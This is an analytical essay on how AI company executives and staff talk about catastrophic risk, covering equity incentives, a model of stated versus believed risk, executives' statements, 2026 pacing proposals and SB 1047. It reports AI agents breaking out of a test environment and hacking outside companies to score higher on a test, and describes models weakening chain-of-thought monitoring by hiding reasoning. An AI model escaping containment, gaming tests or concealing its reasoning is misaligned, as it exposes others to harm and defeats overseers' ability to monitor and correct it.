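# What AI company executives and their technical staff say about catastrophic risk

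## Who speaks for an AI company, and what a difference in statements can show

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many executives and employees of these companies have said publicly that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They have sometimes disagreed about how large that risk is or what to do about it. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees backed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, including 37 who worked for companies that opposed it. In 2026 executives and staff signed the same statement.

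*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Legislators and investors mostly cannot inspect those models, so they have to rely on insiders who can, and decide which of them to believe. When an engineer sounds more frightened than the chief executive of the same company, financial interests may be keeping the chief executive from speaking openly, but the same difference can arise when both say what they believe.

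### Executives, research leads and technical staff

Executives are the chief executives, founders and other officers who speak for a company or set its policy. Their wealth is largely in equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, and they have promised to give most of that wealth away. Investors paid $83 a share when the company went public in November 2026, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. At that price, each co-founder's stake was worth roughly $20 billion.

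Companies differ in who can overrule such people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, describes two further arrangements. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. But the founders together cast 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

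Executives can say more or less what they like, but their statements count as the company's and can affect its business. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks investors should consider.

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who do not speak for the company. They also have a great deal of money at stake, which counts against the idea that only executives have a financial reason to be reassuring. Fortune China (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, and for many employees the equity is worth far more than the salary. Cameron puts employees' holdings before the share sale at about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of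 other awards. The company had around 5,300 employees. By one outside estimate, as many as 2,800 of them had more than $10 million each, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million each.

Staff answer to managers and have little formal say over the company. Anthropic's employees receive a special class of share that lets them vote only on certain matters, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

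Staff face tighter and more detailed limits on what they may say. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee with a safety concern can go to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. Employees can also go to a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first, and the company forbids retaliation for any of these reports. The same policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, which can lead to discipline, outside narrow exceptions in European law.

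Staff at AI companies can also face limits on publishing research. Miles Brundage, who had headed policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and said that publishing on every subject Brundage cared about had become difficult there, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI also had departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. When it was written, only five had publicly reported being released from their agreements.

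Research leads are senior scientists who rank between executives and technical staff and often speak in a personal capacity. Two of them responded in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes both replies.

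Readers do not always distinguish a person's views from their employer's. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing by Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It is also hard to say whether people in some positions write as executives or as scientists. In the same month, an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist published a paper with other researchers in which they urged policymakers to look into AI systems that improve themselves.

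### Belief, statement and policy position

A private belief is what a person actually thinks the chance of catastrophe is. Nobody else can observe it, and the nearest substitute is usually something the person says in confidence. For example, Mills reports that, according to people familiar with the internal debates, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

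A risk statement is anything a person says about how likely or severe a catastrophe would be. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made one on video in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". The video is one of a set of testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former employees. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes these testimonies.

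OpenAI's president and some of its technical staff have openly backed opposing sides on AI regulation. The president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation of the industry. HRKatha reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at the company, gave $200,000 to the opposing side, and that three colleagues who work on safety and alignment gave $5,000 each. OpenAI treats all such giving as personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it wrote that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves, and it asked the public to judge the company's views by what the company says and does openly.

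A donation or a signature doesn't reliably show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. People may oppose a bill they consider useless even if they think catastrophe is quite likely, or support it as a modest precaution even if they think catastrophe is very unlikely. Amodei has put the risk as high as 25%. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits on development Amodei proposed in September 2026 depended on the whole industry acting together. Someone with the same estimate could just as consistently want Anthropic to slow down alone.

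Risk statements also differ in the outcome and time period they cover. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Nanda's is for extinction with no date. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but Axios quotes him on a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios adds that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A difference of a few percentage points between two such numbers is probably not meaningful.

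### Why compare people inside one company

An AI engineer and a university professor may disagree about the risk simply because the engineer has used models that the professor has never seen. Coxon told interviewers that the alarm came from watching the systems improve at first hand, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). An executive and an engineer at the same company share much of this knowledge, since they can use the same unreleased models and know about the same accidents. If they still describe the danger differently, much of the difference probably comes from something other than access to the technology.

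Comparing executives and staff at the same company also avoids mistaking a difference between employers for a difference of rank. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, but OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. If that is even roughly true, comparing an Anthropic engineer with an OpenAI executive would mostly show how the two companies differ.

The shared knowledge has limits. According to The Jerusalem Post, Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found the company becoming more siloed before she left. An engineer on one team may know little about another team's tests and nothing about negotiations with governments or rival companies.

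### A simple model of the gap

Suppose that each person has a private belief about the chance of some clearly defined catastrophe, and that pressure moves the person's public statement away from it:

**stated risk = private belief + shift caused by pressure**

An executive who believes the risk is 15% but says 10% has a shift of minus 5 percentage points. The shift is positive when an executive states a higher risk than they believe. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what technology leaders stand to gain from warning about their own systems, and connects the warnings with an effort to shape how governments control AI. The audience may also affect the shift. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest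 ever from a company about to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who read the filing two days later, thought it played down the danger considerably. Nolan was comparing the filing with an ordinary company's, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the seriousness of the danger. Neither comparison shows what the people who wrote the filing believed.

The public hears only from people who speak, so a second ingredient is needed. For each group, take the average belief of those who speak and subtract the average belief of the whole group. The result shows how untypical the speakers are. The gap between what staff and executives say, on average, is then the sum of three differences:

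**observed gap = difference in average belief + difference in pressure + difference in who speaks**

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last term can matter. A company has 1,000 technical staff and ten executives. Of the staff, 800 put the chance of catastrophe at 6%, 160 put it at 20%, and 40 put it at 50%. The staff average is (800 × 6 + 160 × 20 + 40 × 50) ÷ 1,000, or 10%. The ten executives also average 10%. Everyone who speaks is candid. The executives all speak because that is part of their job, but only the 40 most worried staff, 4% of the total, post online, sign letters or call reporters. A newspaper reader therefore sees an average of 50% from staff and 10% from executives. The 40-point gap comes entirely from who speaks, not from a difference in average belief or from pressure.

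Quite different companies could produce the same headline. In each row of the table below, which again uses invented numbers, the staff who speak say 50% and the executives say 10%.

| What is going on | Difference in average belief | Difference in pressure | Difference in who speaks | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups average 10%; only the most worried staff speak | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
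| Everyone believes 50%; executives say 10% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| All staff believe 50%, all executives believe 10%, and everyone is candid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Staff average 15% but only the most worried speak; executives believe 12% and say 10% | 3 | 2 | 35 | 40 |

When executives and technical staff say the same thing about risk, their statements are no easier to interpret than when they differ. If pressure leads both groups to understate the risk by the same amount, their statements can match even though neither group is being candid. This is a real possibility where engineers and executives own shares in the same company.

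Pressure can also keep people quiet altogether, which appears in the formula as a difference in who speaks. In the example, the silent 960 were less worried than those who spoke. Secret non-disparagement agreements could have the opposite effect, by silencing former employees with serious criticisms and leaving the more contented ones to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that it was easy to mistake the critics' silence for a lack of criticisms.

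### Four explanations and what each predicts

Public statements alone are not enough to separate the terms, so the useful evidence comes from situations that change one of them. The four explanations lead to different expectations about those situations.

Pressure on speech means that people say something other than what they believe because being candid would hurt them. An executive might lose customers, and an engineer might lose a job. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when people can be honest with little risk, for instance in an anonymous survey or after they have left the company. Umoh borrows the economist Albert O. Hirschman's idea that people in a failing institution choose between "exit" and "voice". Leaving gives them the freedom to speak publicly, but they lose the access and influence they would have had by staying.

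This test works only if executives and engineers both become free to speak. If engineers have been holding back as well, anonymity for engineers alone will make the gap look wider. What people say after leaving is also imperfect evidence, because those who leave may have been unhappier than those who stayed, and some may want to distance themselves from work they now regret. Umoh says that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or seeking absolution.

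Motivated belief means that incentives change what people sincerely think. Someone whose fortune depends on a company may find reassuring arguments more convincing than they should. Anonymity would then make no difference, because there is no concealed opinion to reveal. The gap should persist in private and track financial stakes, so among engineers doing similar work, those with large early equity grants would be less worried than recent hires. Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, since senior people tend to hold more equity, but it is one research lead's impression rather than a measurement.

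Incentives could bias what AI company employees believe without changing their estimates of catastrophic risk. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as fully aware of the danger but "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. That theory may be correct, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic's employees, so their incentives could make them more likely to believe it. A survey that asked only for a probability of catastrophe would not detect this bias.

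The groups may also differ because they have different information or responsibilities. If so, their views should differ by role and subject. Engineers who test whether models can escape their controls would differ from both other engineers and executives on that question. Executives would differ from the rest on what competitors and governments are likely to do, and the groups would largely agree about everything else. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks are, which suggests that executives were not getting information from their staff. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about motives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so costs it money, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

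Selection into speaking means that people who sign statements, resign or talk to reporters are not typical of their group. If this explains the gap, the gap should vanish in a representative survey, which reaches a random sample of each group and gets most of them to answer. An anonymous survey without a representative sample is not enough, because the most worried people may also be the most likely to respond. There is good reason to take selection seriously. More than two dozen sources are enough for a strong news story, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at two companies, one of which employed about 5,300. Palisade's videos are part of an effort by people worried about AI to reach the public, so employees who are not worried had little reason to appear in them. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, while engineers who stay in their jobs and think the risk is small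 get no such attention.

These explanations can act together, even in one person. Coxon's alarm came from seeing the technology up close, which is a matter of information. Coxon was also one of the few who resigned publicly, and after leaving could say things that might have been risky to say before. Hubinger and Marks complicate the last explanation, because they backed much of the warning while still employed at Anthropic. At least in that month, research leads at that company could say that AI might kill everyone without having to leave.

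## What executives have said in public, and to whom

The best-known AI executives have spoken publicly about AI risk for more than ten years. Much of this record is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety and lists what their leaders have said about extreme risks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. But its list gives a source for most quotations, so readers can usually check where the person was speaking.

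### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The people running most of the leading companies signed it. Anthropic's signatories included Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei and two other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed with his co-founder Shane Legg and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. The Future of Life Institute does not list anyone from Meta or xAI's best-known founder, Elon Musk.

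The executives who signed publicly acknowledged the danger, so engineers are not simply revealing something that their bosses deny. The executives gave up little by signing, because the statement named no company, law or deadline.

A second statement, in October 2025, went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three did. Executives had called the risk a global priority, but they didn't back a ban on what their companies were trying to build. The fifteen employees who signed were a very small part of the three companies' workforces.

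### Altman's changing tone

Altman's statements have changed more than those of any other chief executive in this group. In the table below, the entries up to February 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute. The later ones come from Umoh and two Axios reports, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

| Date | Audience | What Altman said |
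|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Public remark | AI will "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" |
| 2015 | Readers of his blog | Machine intelligence is something to be afraid of |
| January 2023 | Press | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| 2023 | Readers of OpenAI's blog | OpenAI will proceed as if the risks are "existential" |
| May 2023 | US Senate | The government should license AI developers and require outside audits |
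| May 2025 | US Senate | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI |
| 2025 | Readers of his blog | Living through the arrival of superintelligence "will feel impressive but manageable" |
| February 2026 | Summit in India | "We probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms" |
| Summer 2026 | Reporters at the US Capitol | Pacing development is "in everyone's interest" |
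| Summer 2026 | Listeners to an investing podcast | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| 2026, after the July security incident | Followers on X | OpenAI always said it would act if capabilities outran safety |
| September 2026 | *Fortune* | AI could escape human control, and companies should pace its development |

Altman made the sharpest reversal, speaking to senators both times. In 2023 he asked them for licensing, and two years later he told them that requiring government approval would be a disaster. A new administration had taken office in between, so the political climate had changed.

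OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is better evidence that the audience mattered. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company lobbied European Union officials to weaken parts of the AI Act in the same year that Altman asked the Senate for licences. OpenAI argued that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. The European law was close to passing, while the American licence was only an idea, and it is much easier to ask for a hypothetical law than to accept a real one. The two positions could still be consistent, since a person can want one kind of rule and dislike another.

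OpenAI's commercial position explains part of the record. Altman made the 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI model to advertise. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead after the success of ChatGPT, and a licensing system would have been a heavier burden on companies trying to catch up. By 2025 its rivals were much closer, and it could have lost its lead while waiting for approval. Up to that point, the record is what one would expect if commercial interest shaped Altman's statements. That explanation fits less well in 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. If executives generally play down danger for investors, Altman should have sounded calmer then, but he went on an investing podcast and talked about slowing development.

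Evidence about the technology better explains what executives said in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman issued his new warnings soon afterward.

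The milder tone of 2025 is harder to explain by evidence, because no researcher had solved the problem of controlling a system smarter than people. Altman may have noticed that millions of people were using chatbots without disaster, and he argued in an essay that year that society adapts quickly. OpenAI also stayed gloomier than its chief executive. In a November 2025 post, it described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down to study them. The changes in Altman's tone probably had no single cause. The incident explains his return to warning well, while politics and competition better explain the lull before it.

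### Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk

Amodei has been steadier. In July 2023 he told Congress that AI could help people create biological weapons within two or three years. In February 2025 he published a statement on Anthropic's website calling the governments' AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" and asking for more urgency. In January 2026 his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether we were mature enough to use it. He also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By June he worried that governments move too slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared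 political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

His warnings come with large promises. On a podcast in 2026, he said he was 90% to 95% certain that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. That forecast gives worried listeners a reason for caution, but it may also encourage investors to buy shares.

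Hassabis has also been fairly consistent in his public statements, most of them in interviews. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and must not delay its response in the same way. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be.

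Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, works for the same corporate group as Hassabis but talks about risk quite differently. At the Paris summit that disappointed Amodei, Pichai said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". His message for the 2026 summit in India dealt with unequal access to technology, changes in work and the need for governments to set rules. The Future of Life Institute concludes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Google's do not. Both men have a great deal to gain from Google's success, so financial interest alone doesn't explain the difference. It may come from their jobs, since Hassabis leads a research laboratory, while Pichai speaks for a company whose advertisers, phone buyers and shareholders mostly didn't come to it for superintelligence.

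Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024 that he lay awake thinking about an untrustworthy government or company gaining a very strong AI. He took the fear of biological weapons seriously but described deception by AI as a "longer-term theoretical" risk. In August 2026 he published an essay on similar lines. *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays* (Parekh, 2026) compared it with statements by thirteen other people and organisations, and found that nearly all the American ones named loss of control as the main danger. Zuckerberg named concentration of power, and his remedy was to give billions of people their own superintelligence and to resume releasing open models, which anyone can download. That remedy is also Meta's product. The leaders who fear loss of control want controls run by governments and a few laboratories, namely their own. Both remedies suit the companies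 whose executives propose them, so a convenient fit does not by itself show that anyone is insincere.

Musk has said much the same thing to almost everybody. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He told senators in September 2023 that there was an "above zero" chance that it would kill everyone, and in October 2024 he told a summit in Saudi Arabia that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. In 2026 he told jurors that AI "could kill us all", though he was suing Altman at the time and had an obvious reason to stress the danger. These warnings don't seem to have led to much caution at xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and its reviewers gave the company an F.

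### The turn of 2026

By mid-2026, the leading companies had started to talk about slowing down. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. Hassabis also said he would support a pause. These offers were heavily conditional. As the Future of Life Institute points out, several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop together on terms that outsiders could verify, and no company promised to go first. In July, staff and some executives signed a joint statement asking the US government for tools to pace automated AI research.

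Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most technical of the warnings in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on September 6. He argued that the company's progress could probably continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. His main concern was that alignment may not carry over to new situations. Developers reward a model for behaving well in training, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of how it will behave in unfamiliar circumstances. The agents in the July incident followed a rule against manipulating people, yet they broke into computers unrelated to their task.

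OpenAI's main safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that text in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that this safeguard is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

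Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or auditors could enforce shared safety standards. In the same essay, he said OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he also said he did not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up research.

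Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as AI helped to build its own successors, and because the July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refused to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

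Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that the models of 2026 give researchers plenty to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the clearest claim by any of these executives that their position follows the evidence. The argument is plausible, but it also means that Anthropic spent the intervening years building the systems that made the slowdown necessary.

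Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

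PBS News (2026) reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that executives' warnings were meeting resistance in Washington. A month later, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability there.

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a broader power to pace development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He still rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes people can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he added.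 In the same week, OpenAI's leaders called for companies to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is fairly close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023 and then rejected in 2025.

### What the companies did

OpenAI visibly slowed down before Anthropic did. After the July incident, it delayed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety rules. It also paused some other model work. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

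OpenAI was rewriting those safety rules at the time, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the rules will constrain the company in future. Its motives were probably mixed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, pressure inside an AI company can push executives towards caution as well as reassurance.

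In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

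Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that pausing pretraining for that long would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

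The waiting periods do more, because they apply again with each new model. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their result is not an independent check. On any of these figures, the measures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared them to slowing from 90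 km/h to 85 while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

These estimates measure how much safer the delay makes the world, not how much Anthropic gives up. A company can give up something valuable without changing the course of the industry, especially when its rivals carry on. The sacrifice is what counts as evidence of sincerity, and its size here is unclear. A six-week delay could matter a great deal to a company with a two-month lead. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice.

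In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments in its safety policy, including one on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that it did not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety in 2026, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. Hassabis doesn't run Google's lobbying, but his support for a pause would be more convincing if Google's trade associations were not working against milder rules.

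### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Many people think the warnings are good for business. In the previous section's formula, this would be a positive shift, with executives stating more risk than they believe. Critics mainly describe the warnings as marketing or as an attempt at regulatory capture. The marketing charge is that a warning that a product might overthrow humanity also implies to customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. The regulatory capture charge is that the warnings help the industry shape regulation for its own benefit, usually by making life harder for new competitors.

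Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has made the second charge most fully. He calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and says the real near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He thinks some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would entrench their power and lock out smaller firms. Mistral is one of those smaller firms, so Mensch has a commercial interest too. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules to protect their position and keep out newcomers.

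Quartz came closer to calling the warnings marketing when it described Amodei's January essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the danger itself as "complete B.S.", according to an earlier Future of Life Institute record.

Karpf made a more careful criticism, which accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf objected to letting people in that position decide how fast the industry should go. Motivated belief can lead even a sincere executive to design rules that suit the company, perhaps without noticing, so evidence of sincerity does not answer this criticism.

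Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. Some readers believe him, including saanyaojha, who in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* saw him as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming. This impression of his character doesn't show that he is sincere, since a skilled marketer would hope to create the same one.

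Musk was warning about AI in 2014 and Altman in 2015, before either had an AI company to promote. Amodei researched AI's risks in 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic. These men did not invent the fear of AI as marketing, though it may well have become good marketing later.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws and immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company seeking protection from competitors would usually want both. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can mostly exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The proposed waiting period would also bind whichever company had the strongest new model, which at the time was arguably Anthropic.

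None of this refutes the charge. A rich company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a poor one that has just reached the frontier. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to win over rivals, but it is also what a leading company would want, because it would keep its lead if everyone slowed down.

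### Statements that would tell the explanations apart

An executive who follows the evidence should become more worried after an accident and less worried after real progress on safety, and should tell investors, senators and customers roughly the same thing. Consistency across audiences is the more useful test, because almost any executive will express concern just after a public accident. Altman's statements in the summer of 2026 pass this test reasonably well. OpenAI failed it in 2023, when Altman asked Washington to require licences while the company lobbied against obligations in Brussels.

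If the warnings were marketing, we would expect them to emphasize how powerful the technology is, leave out embarrassing failures, and cluster around product launches and fundraising. Amodei's prediction of a country of geniuses fits this pattern fairly well. Pachocki's account of a weakening safeguard does not, because customers learn from it only that OpenAI finds its own models harder to monitor, which an executive trying to impress buyers would have little reason to publish.

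The terms of the rules a company supports are better evidence about regulatory capture than the tone of its warnings. A company seeking protection would probably favour requirements that weigh most on small competitors, and lose interest in any rule that threatens its own lead. The best evidence would come from a company whose position changes. If Anthropic fell behind and still supported a waiting period that no longer held back its rivals, or stayed ahead and accepted a longer wait for itself, the capture theory would look much weaker. If it began to ask for exemptions, or for federal law to override the states after all, the critics would have a strong case. A similar test is due in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start the training run it postponed. Amodei said the company had not yet met the security and alignment standard it wanted for that model, and the embedded evaluators may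 be able to judge whether it has met that standard by then.

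## The 2024 employee letter for California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, executives and employees of the same AI companies publicly took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and 37 of their employees signed a letter in September supporting it. The executives and employees could have been equally worried about AI and still disagreed about the bill.

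### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 applied only to developers of very large models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the final text in a database of AI laws, defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Anyone who trained such a model further, or "fine-tuned" it, also counted as a developer if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation.

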